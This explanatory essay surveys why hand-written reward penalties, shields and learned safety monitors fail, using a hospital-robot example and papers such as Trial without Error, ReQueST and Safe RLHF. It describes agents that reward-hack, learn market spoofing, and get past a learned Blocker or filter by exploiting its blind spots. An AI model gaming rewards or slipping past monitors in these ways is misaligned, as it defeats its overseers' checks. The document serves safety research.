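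The Arbital article doubts that learning from examples would work, for a related reason. Although "poisonous" is a single word, the set of poisonous molecules is extremely complicated, and a few labelled molecules wouldn't reveal its boundary. The boundary of "low-value" may be similarly hard to learn. The article favours having an AI choose only from cautiously defined categories of approved strategies. The hospital could do this by giving the robot a list of permitted corridors, but the robot then couldn't use any safe short cut missing from the list.

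Some developers already train models on examples of past failures. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes turning cases of reward hacking by its model into training examples, which the company used before the main reinforcement learning stage. Xiaomi also removed leaked solutions from the coding tasks, searched for new exploits and audited the model throughout training.

### Making harmless plans the better choice

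However, designers don't have to ban every harmful plan, as long as those they leave are less attractive to the agent than a harmless one. Suppose a hospital robot has four harmful routes through the ward, with returns of 10, 9.8, 8 and 5.5, and a careful route that returns 6. Each ban on the best remaining harmful route lowers the most the robot can gain by causing harm. After three bans that is 5.5, so the robot does better on the careful route and the hospital can stop adding bans.

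A broad limit can replace several bans. If the hospital capped the reward at 6 per trip, no route through the ward would have an advantage. Any collision penalty above zero would then make the careful route better than the short cut, and the range of coefficients that works would widen from 57–200 to 0–200. However, the robot would have no incentive to find a faster route that was also safe.

Supporters of this reply would combine several such limits for a powerful AI, including a cap on how much output counts, a deadline, and a rule that the AI earns nothing if it causes a death. Seizing control of the world while meeting all three would be far harder than doing the job honestly. But caps and deadlines make an AI less useful for large or long tasks, which gives developers a reason to relax them. The limits also depend on a clock that the AI can't change and a workable definition of causing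 a death. If a more capable courier found a way to raise the fourth route's return from 5.5 to 7, the hospital would need another ban.

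## Why can designers not list every unsafe situation?

Before training starts, the designer of a safety filter or safety penalty must provide a test that separates safe situations from unsafe ones. The hospital's test might be whether the bumper sensor registers a bump, or whether the robot is in the ward.

### Counting the situations

Suppose 30 yes-or-no features describe the courier's surroundings, such as whether the floor is wet, whether a door is open and whether a child is nearby. They can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. Reviewing one combination per second without a break would take 34 years. Each extra feature doubles the time, so 40 features would take about 35,000 years.

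An agent may be unsafe even if its designers get nearly every situation right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. An agent that agrees with people about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1.0 will choose the crash.

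The paper proves that if people rate no outcome as a perfect 1, one such error is enough to permit the worst result, however many outcomes there are. With 30 switches, the agent could agree with people about all but one of a billion settings and still pick the worst. If people rate many outcomes as perfect, more errors are needed, because the agent must undervalue all of those too. The theorem shows that such errors are possible, but not that training is likely to produce them.

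But large numbers alone prove little, because one rule can cover a huge number of situations. "Stop if someone is within a metre of the front bumper" depends on one feature and covers half a billion combinations. At the junction, a ban on turning both trains at once prevents the crash.

Some ways of sorting situations into safe and unsafe have no short rule. N situations can be labelled in 2ᴺ ways, but there are far fewer short descriptions. With a billion situations, fewer than one labelling in 500 has a description at least ten binary digits shorter than the full list of labels. Real hazards aren't arbitrary labellings, though. Driving into people is dangerous in wet and dry corridors for the same reason, so one rule covers both. Designers have difficulty with the harms that no short rule captures.

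### Harms that escape short rules

Whether an action is harmful can depend on context. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, return to the example of a robot that moves boxes past a vase. The rule "Don't break the vase" can be wrong if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need. It may be right again if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery. To apply the rule well, the robot needs to know about people who aren't in the room.

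Other harms depend on intent, or on a series of individually acceptable actions. Spoofing, a kind of market manipulation, involves both. A trader who owns some shares places orders to buy more at slightly below the current price. Other traders see the apparent demand and bid the price up. The first trader then sells the shares and cancels the orders. United States law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Placing and cancelling orders are both ordinary, so a rule applied to one action at a time can't identify spoofing.

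In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) describes a trader who buys, places three bids, sells and then cancels the three bids. The trader appears to be spoofing, but the same eight actions in a different order can rule that out.

Byrd tested whether an agent trained only to make money would learn to spoof. The agent traded in a simulated stock market with about 1,000 other traders, including ten high-frequency traders that reacted to visible orders. A separate neural network, trained on examples from a hand-written spoofing program, scored how much the agent's recent actions looked like spoofing, from 0 to 1.

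| Agent | Average profit per day | Average spoofing score | Average loss of the high-frequency traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy at once, sell or wait | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Can also place and cancel bids | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| The same, with profits scaled down by the score | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| The same, with the score used to steer its choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

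The agent that could place and cancel bids learned to spoof, although its reward depended only on profits and transaction costs. Removing those actions prevented spoofing completely, but this hand-written constraint also ruled out honest uses of them, and the agent earned less than 1 per cent as much.

The agents guided by the detector earned about 50 times as much as the restricted one, and the high-frequency traders lost nearly 50 times as much to them. Some of those losses may reflect fair competition, and some may be harm that the detector didn't recognise. The experiment can't separate the two because it defines spoofing as a high detector score. Byrd accepts that this kind of guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises.

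According to guidance from the American futures regulator, reckless trading does not count as spoofing. A program that learned to spoof by trial and error might therefore break no law, even if other traders lost as much as they would to a human spoofer.

Designers also fail to imagine some harms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention Google's photo-tagging software, which labelled Black people as gorillas. A reward for accurate tags that treated all mistakes alike would penalize this one no more than confusing two breeds of dog. Designers can easily write a rule against such a mistake after it has happened.

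### Rewarding only part of what people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the things a reward leaves out. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising. A robot's reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing that reward as far as it can.

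Suppose the hospital values fast deliveries and patients' sleep. Faster robots make more noise, so each extra unit of speed reduces sleep by one unit. A unit of sleep is always worth 1 to the hospital. The first ten extra units of speed are worth 2 each, and later ones are worth 0.5 each. The robot's reward depends only on speed.

| Extra speed | Sleep lost | Total gain to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
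| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | −10 |
| 230 | 230 | −100 |

The robot's reward rises with every row, but the hospital's gain peaks at ten units and then falls. If patients can lose at most 20 units of sleep, the robot stops there and the hospital is still better off than when it started, but if they can lose 50, the hospital ends up worse off.

The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or has utility below u. Under this assumption, for any u, however low, and any attribute that the reward omits, there is a threshold B such that, if the omitted attribute can fall below B, maximising the reward eventually brings utility down to u or lower. This holds for every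 continuous reward that increases with the attributes it includes, and for every optimisation method.

A penalty for lost sleep would add sleep to the reward, but the robot could still sacrifice something else, such as the staff's use of the corridors. Adding penalties one at a time avoids the theorem's conclusion only if they cover everything important, or if whatever they leave out can't get much worse.

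The conclusion is bleak partly because the assumptions are strong. The model assumes that the robot optimises without limit and can always gain a little of what the reward counts by giving up what the reward omits. A courier with a low top speed would never reach the lower rows of the table. Cross and colleagues report Neth's 2026 objection that the model considers only rewards that ignore some attributes completely. A designer might instead use a simplified reward that responds a little to everything. Cross and colleagues reply with a condition under which a reward that depends on every attribute can still be catastrophic.

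Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. The first is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that a suitable reward can rise only when the person's utility rises. This requires protecting a large and unknown set of things, which is what impact penalties are meant to do. The second is to keep changing the reward. The hospital would reward speed for the first ten units, while speed matters more than sleep, and then stop the robot or give it a new reward.

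This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and if any loss of sleep it causes brings some gain in speed. Without the second condition, the robot might cause a large loss of sleep for almost no gain in speed as soon as it started. The only plan that guarantees no loss would then be to switch it off immediately.

### Incomplete contracts

People face a similar problem when they write contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The promise doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies the payment for every action in every state of the world, and they have long accepted that such contracts are usually impossible to write.

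Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons:

- The people writing a contract can't think of every circumstance, and neither can the people writing a reward.
- Even when they could think of more, the extra work may cost too much.
- Courts can't enforce a term if nobody can observe or verify what happened. In the same way, a designer can't reward something that no known method can teach or measure.
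- Both sides may leave gaps on purpose and plan to fill them once they know more.

Contracts still work reasonably well because their written words aren't the whole agreement. A person hired to move boxes will walk round a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases. They know that if they broke it they might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel guilty, and that a court would probably read a duty to avoid it into the contract. The robot is guided only by its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to let AI systems draw on outside norms similarly. They don't propose programming in a community's norms one by one, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

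Economic research also suggests that adding penalties only for the harms that are easy to measure can make matters worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that a fixed salary can be better for this reason. Similarly, if a hospital heavily penalised a robot for collisions but couldn't measure obstruction, the robot might block a busy doorway until everyone had gone.

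The comparison with employees is imperfect because a designer chooses an AI's goal, while employees arrive with their own interests. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a misspecified reward creates a similar conflict, and therefore much of the economic analysis still applies.

### Shields built from formal rules

Designers don't always have to find the dangerous situations themselves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the designer writes down what must never happen, and an algorithm works out which actions could lead to it. The designer writes these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the tank is always less than full", and also supplies a simplified model of how the environment can behave.

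The algorithm treats the problem as a game in which, at each turn, the environment does anything the model allows and the system then chooses an action. The algorithm finds every state from which the system can follow the rules forever, whatever the environment does. The resulting shield blocks any action that might lead outside this set of states.

The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when a valve is open. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The specification has only four clauses: one against running dry, one against overflowing and two about the valve. The algorithm derives from these clauses that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit the designer never had to think of. From 93 litres, the level could reach 99 in three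 seconds if 6 litres flowed in and none flowed out. The valve clauses also show that a rule can cover a sequence of actions, provided the designer can describe the sequence.

If the model is correct, the agent never breaks the rules during or after training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. The shield blocks an action only if the model shows that it could lead to a violation. Shielding is a good answer to the counting argument because the work needed to build the shield depends on the rules and the simplified model, not on details that don't affect safety.

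However, the guarantee holds only if the two things the designer supplies are correct. If a fault let in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. A cautious model allows for more than the environment can do, so the shield also blocks harmless actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a driving-simulator shield that used a conservative model, which needed tuning for each application. The shield's behaviour was undefined when events departed from the model.

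Newer tools reduce the work of building a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model of a small grid world with one command, but a hospital has no program code from which to generate such a model. Other methods learn an approximate model while the agent trains, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) notes that these methods can offer provable safety only with a formal guarantee of the model's accuracy.

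Even with a perfect model of the environment, a shield enforces only the rules its designers wrote. It could stop the courier from ever driving into a person and still let it park across a fire exit if no rule forbids that.

### Unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers have to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough without a complete list of dangers. The automotive standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers dangers that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, including those caused by an inadequate specification. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A separate part of the standard covers unknown hazardous scenarios and includes an evaluation of the risk that remains from them.

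According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from an automotive standards association, the evidence must show that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones. The standard also includes a process for evaluating and resolving problems that appear on the road after release.

Testing can put an upper bound on the likely rate of unknown hazards. If the chance of meeting a new hazard is p per trip, the chance of meeting none in N trips is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/N. If the hospital's courier made 3,000 test trips without meeting a new kind of hazard, the hospital could be 95 per cent confident that the chance of meeting one was below about 1 in 1,000 per trip.

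This reasoning assumes that somebody would notice a new hazard and that later trips resemble the test trips. Further training can break the second assumption. If an unlisted hazard comes with a higher reward, as the side door to the ward did, the agent will learn to seek it out, and an event that was rare in testing can become routine. The calculation also gives no upper limit on how much harm the hazard could do.

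### When a list can be complete

In narrow domains, a designer can often list everything that matters. A robot arm with six joints has infinitely many possible positions, but 12 numbers, a minimum and a maximum angle for each joint, are enough to stop it from bending any joint too far. Byrd gives the example of a two-legged robot that is forbidden from moving in ways that would push its centre of gravity past a tipping point. "Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding" lists several driving rules that a designer can state formally, including staying in lane, stopping at red lights and obeying the speed limit.

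Limits like these work because the harm depends on a few quantities that the machine can measure at once, and the same threshold applies regardless of anyone's intentions. A speed cap can also reduce harms that nobody has listed, because it lowers the energy of a collision with any object. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a 50-kilogram courier carries 100 joules at 2 metres per second but 25 at 1 metre per second.

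Similarly, ISO's standard on unknown hazards is not intended for existing functions that engineers have well-trusted ways to test, such as airbags and electronic stability control.

A list of constraints can cover one kind of harm completely and do nothing to prevent another. A robot arm's joint limits protect its joints, but they don't stop it from knocking over a cup. That may not matter in a locked cage with no cups or people, but in a kitchen the designer would also have to anticipate everything the arm could break and everyone it could hurt.

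### Fixed rules or judgement?

The alternative to a longer list is a system that can judge new cases for itself. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude language models, and generally favours judgement over strict rules. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate. Their main drawback is that the people who write them often fail to anticipate a situation, and following the rules rigidly can then defeat their purpose.

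Anthropic thinks clear rules make most sense when mistakes would be so severe that predictability becomes critical, when a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to try to manipulate the model. It therefore keeps a short list of "hard constraints" that Claude should never break, such as a ban on giving significant help to a biological weapons attack. The list doesn't need to cover every harm, because Claude is supposed to use its judgement for the rest.

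Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If it trained Claude to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that wasn't in the person's interest, Claude might come to care more about protecting itself than about helping people. This is based on Anthropic's current understanding of how training generalises.

A hard constraint in Claude's constitution, unlike a safety filter, works only if training has made the model follow it. Anthropic says training is still far from perfect and a model could have harmful values. Anthropic therefore also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct it, even when Claude is confident it is right.

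## Can people teach an agent what is unsafe?

People can often recognise dangers that they couldn't have listed beforehand. A porter who saw the courier robot rolling towards a patient on crutches would know that it should stop, even if nobody had written a rule about crutches. Several research groups have therefore tried to replace the designer's list with a learned test. People judge examples, and a neural network learns to predict their judgements of new ones.

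The network will make some mistakes, and if it labels a high-reward unsafe action as safe, the agent can learn to exploit that mistake, just as it exploited the bumper sensor.

### A person who blocks actions

In *Trial without Error*, William Saunders and three colleagues put a person between a learning agent and three Atari video games. At each step, the person saw the game and the action the agent proposed. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person for the rest of the agent's training, which lasted another 12 to 24 hours.

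Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level. A last-moment correction could prevent any of these, so the person didn't need to be good at the game.

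Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the person and then the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not seen in training, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But the zone in Pong is simple enough that a designer could have written the rule by hand. Road Runner is a better test of whether learning can replace hand-written rules, because the agent can die in many ways.

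### Why the penalty alone failed

The researchers also trained agents with the penalty but without the Blocker. At first, a person blocked every catastrophe. After that, nothing blocked the agent, but it lost reward for each catastrophe it caused. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited all rewards to between −1 and 1, which ruled out a penalty of that size.

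These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. To find out why, the researchers took an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still attempted a catastrophe. They counted with learning on and off, and with the agent either choosing actions partly at random or always taking its most probable action.

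| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| On | Partly by chance | 0.012 |
| On | Most probable | 0.079 |
| Off | Partly by chance | 0.003 |
| Off | Most probable | 0 |

Removing randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. This suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it learns from new data. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops getting examples of how bad the zone is, and later updates can erase what it learned. It then enters the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

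So a penalty can be large enough to make the best policy safe without keeping the agent safe while it learns. This matters less if the designer stops training before using the agent, although the policy could still be unsafe if training stopped at a bad moment.

### The agent that got past the Blocker

In a known Road Runner exploit, the agent dies at the right moment to repeat part of the first level, where it can score more than on the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this exploit, and deaths were rare for most of training. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another form. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed because that position looked unlike the others in its training data. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without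 oversight.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting labels, and trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

This failure was easy to fix, but testing the Blocker on ordinary play wouldn't necessarily have revealed it. The early agent rarely went to the top of the screen, so the error had almost no effect until the agent learned that dying there increased its reward. In Pong, the agent had no such reward for entering the forbidden zone. The lower death rate also came from correcting labels after the deaths had happened, which is too late when the catastrophe is real.

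### The cost of watching

*Trial without Error* gives a formula for the time a person must spend watching:

C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, N was 120 and ρ was 166, which gives about 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours.

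Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was already that careful would have taken about 110 days. The safer an agent is, the longer a person has to wait for examples of what it should not do. If the courier's Blocker needed 120 near-collisions, and near-collisions were as common as collisions are in the original example, a person would have to watch about 1,200 trips by the short cut or 4,000 by the careful route.

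Some games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, would take even longer. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames. The environment must also run slowly enough for the person to step in.

The researchers suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, or calling the person only when the agent nears an unfamiliar situation. The second idea moves the difficulty to the program that decides when to call. If that program misses a new kind of catastrophe, nobody will be watching when it happens.

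### Asking about imagined behaviour

People could judge dangerous behaviour without waiting for it if the agent could imagine it first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method of this kind called ReQueST, which works as follows:

1. A neural network learns to simulate the environment from recorded behaviour. Given a state and an action, it predicts the next state.
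2. The system uses this simulator to invent trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.
3. A person labels each step of a trajectory as good, unsafe or neutral, and a set of neural networks learns to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward, so together the networks form a reward model.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied with the reward model. The agent then plans its actions with the simulator and the learned reward.

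The system generates four kinds of trajectory: those on which the networks disagree most, those unlike anything the person has labelled, those with the lowest predicted reward, and those with the highest. The low-reward trajectories supply examples of danger. If the reward model has a loophole, the high-reward trajectories are likely to exploit it, and the person can label them as bad before any real agent exploits it.

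To invent a trajectory τ, the system maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well τ fits the chosen kind, p(τ) is its probability according to the simulator, and λ sets how realistic it must be. If λ is too low, the person may see meaningless images, and if it is too high, the system may never propose the rare situations that matter.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task with a trap. The agent started far from the trap during training and close to it in the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which used labels only for states the agent had reached, never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The researchers had chosen the starting points so that those agents would rarely encounter the trap during training, and a program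 with perfect knowledge supplied the labels.

### ReQueST with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used human data for a harder task. The agent saw a 3D arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena.

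| What people supplied | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration, to train the simulator | About 15,000 runs | 160 person-hours |
| Rewards for randomly generated clips | 500 clips | 8 person-hours |
| Rewards for clips with very high or low predicted reward | 200 clips | 2 person-hours |

People drew a curve for each clip instead of choosing labels. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge. The curves gave the reward model much more information than simple labels did. With labels, the agent barely managed to eat one apple per episode, partly because only about ten of the 500 random clips showed it eating anything.

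The ReQueST agent had between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, depending on the size of the arena. Rahtz and colleagues summarise this as a tenfold reduction. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell more than 900 times in training. It learned to eat all three apples, while the ReQueST agent ate two on average. The ordinary agent received a reward of 1 for each apple and a penalty of 1 for each fall, and raising the penalty to 5 or 10 stopped it from learning the task.

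All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the people exploring the arena. Safety during training therefore depends on these people rather than the agent, and they may be able to avoid falls by taking more care. Removing the runs with falls from the simulator's training data did not significantly change the finished agent's safety.

In another version, the ordinary agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept the reward high for the rest of the episode, and it barely did the task. ReQueST didn't use that distance as its reward, and people drew negative values for clips in which the agent came near the blocks. ReQueST was the only method tested that could do the task, although its agent still sometimes touched the blocks.

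ReQueST can thus find some of the reward model's mistakes before the agent can exploit them, but only those that the simulator can show and a person can recognise. Rahtz and colleagues accept that future systems might tamper with their rewards in ways people can't recognise. They also note that some situations become unsafe without first passing through nearly unsafe states that people could mark. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its grip.

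The agent's reward also had a hand-written part, because the agent would have learned from the curves alone to stand beside an apple forever. It earned a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward was high and then dropped sharply within 15 steps, which usually meant it had eaten an apple. In principle, an agent could earn the same bonus by walking up to an apple and quickly turning away.

### Learning the policy from a parent

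*PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) trains the agent's policy to predict directly which action a person, the "parent", would prefer, instead of learning a reward. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent stops and offers the parent two possible actions, and the parent picks one or rejects both. In familiar surroundings, the parent compares recordings of the agent's past behaviour.

They tested this in a gridworld with water that kills the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning caused about 2,300 deaths before it found the best policy, while a cautious version of Parenting averaged 0.6 deaths and about 49 questions to the parent. The parent in these tests was a program that always answered correctly, so the figures don't show how well the method would work with a person who was tired or made mistakes.

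Frye and Feige had a mathematical reason for not learning a reward. If people compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes none of their comparisons, but it can change the best policy. In the paper's example, a safe route takes seven steps and earns 1, while a harmful one takes five and earns 0. Subtracting 1 from the reward for each step gives −6 for the safe route and −5 for the harmful one. The comparisons fit both rewards equally well, so the designer has to choose between them in some other way.

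A policy learned from one-step choices can't plan further ahead than its parent. So as the agent improves, it shows the parent longer clips that reveal the benefits of an unfamiliar move. In a plant-watering test, this let the agent water more plants than the parent's own strategy would have. But the parent still judges what the clip shows, so if the agent could make dry plants look watered to the parent too, the parent would unknowingly reward the trick.

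### Learning limits from demonstrations

People can also show an agent a limit by keeping to it. If human porters always take the careful route even though the courier's reward favours the short cut, there may be something wrong with the short cut. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning makes this inference automatically.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network to estimate which actions are allowed in which states, based on the behaviour of a human or other expert. The agent first learns to maximise reward within the network's current limits. The network is then updated to be more permissive about the expert's actions and stricter about the agent's, and the cycle repeats. An extra training term favours the fewest limits that explain the expert's behaviour.

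In one test, the agent earned a reward of 3 each time it moved onto a marked square of a racetrack. Without limits, it moved back and forth over one marked square instead of driving around the track. With limits inferred from an expert that drove properly, it matched the expert. Limits learned from a simulated four-legged robot also worked for a different robot and for one with two disabled legs. When two simpler methods were used, the transferred limits prevented violations but were so broad that agents earned less reward than agents that ignored the limits.

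During training, this method corrects for the agent's exploits by treating any high-reward behaviour that the expert avoids as evidence of a limit. The correction stops when the network stops learning, and a later agent may find gaps the first one missed. The method can also produce a rule from what is only a habit. If porters avoid the ward only because they prefer the other corridor's view, the robot may learn that the ward is forbidden.

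Newer methods still leave some violations. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the human demonstrators kept their measured cost at zero. In one task, agents trained with the paper's method, SafeQIL, averaged a cost of about 29, which was 92 per cent below that of an agent trained without constraints. Agents trained with two other methods came close to that reduction but earned only 14 and 20 per cent of the unconstrained agent's reward.

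An agent can also learn safety limits from people's comparisons. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers limits from these preferences, and notes that earlier work often assumed the limits had a particular mathematical form or needed feedback on individual states. Many methods also need someone to separate the task from the safety requirements beforehand. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tries to avoid this by learning from judgements that mix several unknown aims.

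### Treating the written reward as evidence

The designer has already given one judgement by writing a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat that function as evidence of what the designer wants and take into account where the designer tested it.

Their model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the test environment. For a true reward w and a written reward w̃, it says that

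P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true return of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the tests, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses this to work backwards from the written reward to the true rewards that could explain it. If the tests contained no lava, for example, they give no information about whether lava is good or bad.

The agent then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards. Suppose the hospital tested its courier only on dry floors, and three rewards fit those tests equally well. The first adds 5 for crossing a wet patch, the second adds 0 and the third adds −10. A direct route over the patch returns 10 before that amount is added, and a dry detour returns 6.

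| Route | If wet floor adds 5 | If it adds 0 | If it adds −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the wet patch | 15 | 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Dry detour | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that used the average would cross the wet patch. One that planned for the worst case would take the detour, even if nobody had listed wet floors as a danger.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld where lava appeared only after the designer had written the reward. Agents that took the reward literally often crossed the lava, while agents that used the method mostly avoided it, even in a version with no separate measurement for lava. The method also helped when two sensors had always given matching readings in the tests but gave different readings for lava. The agent chose a target that both sensors recognised, so a loophole in one sensor was not enough to attract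 it. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known terrain types, because lava could then be classified as the goal.

This caution would also make the agent avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava, and the researchers expect that it will need to ask the designer further questions. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develops that idea by combining batches of questions with risk-averse planning under uncertain rewards.

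The method also gives little protection against mistakes in situations the designer did test. If the hospital had tested the courier in the busy ward and kept a reward that ignored collisions, then under the model, that choice would count as evidence that the short cut was acceptable.

### Learned costs for language models

Developers of language models use human judgements on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on the predicted reward. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a version called Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model on separate comparisons of harm. The language model then maximises reward while keeping its average predicted cost under a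 limit, usually by Lagrangian training.

The cost model learns from pairs in which people have marked one answer as less safe. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the usual assumption, under which the probability that people will judge answer A less safe than answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(c(A) − c(B))),

where c is the cost. A difference of 2 means that people will pick A about 88 per cent of the time. Only differences matter here, as in Frye and Feige's example, so comparisons alone can't say where "safe" ends. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out a related flaw. When both answers are harmless, the cost model must still give one of them a higher cost, and this can mislead training. The paper replaces the comparison-based cost model with a language model trained by supervised learning to judge harm.

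*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) argues that learned constraints reduce reward hacking, because training penalises or rules out any attempt to gain reward by breaking them. This applies only to violations that the learned model recognises. When the model misses one, the agent still gets the full reward, as it did in the earlier experiments that penalised only detected cheating.

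*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines this problem in a method that doesn't change the language model. The system generates N answers to a prompt, discards those that a learned filter classifies as unsafe, and returns the remaining answer with the highest predicted reward. The filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, and selecting for the highest predicted reward can favour them.

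A calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 10 per cent of answers are unsafe and the filter misses one in 20 of them, so 0.5 per cent of all answers are unsafe and pass the filter. In the worst case, every unsafe answer has a higher predicted reward than every safe one. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one passes the filter. For N answers, the probability of this is 1 − 0.995ᴺ.

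| Answers generated | Chance of returning an unsafe one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

If reward were unrelated to safety, the risk would stay at about 0.5 per cent however many answers the system generated. In the worst case, the risk would still reach 39 per cent with a filter that missed a tenth as many unsafe answers, but it would take 1,000 answers instead of 100.
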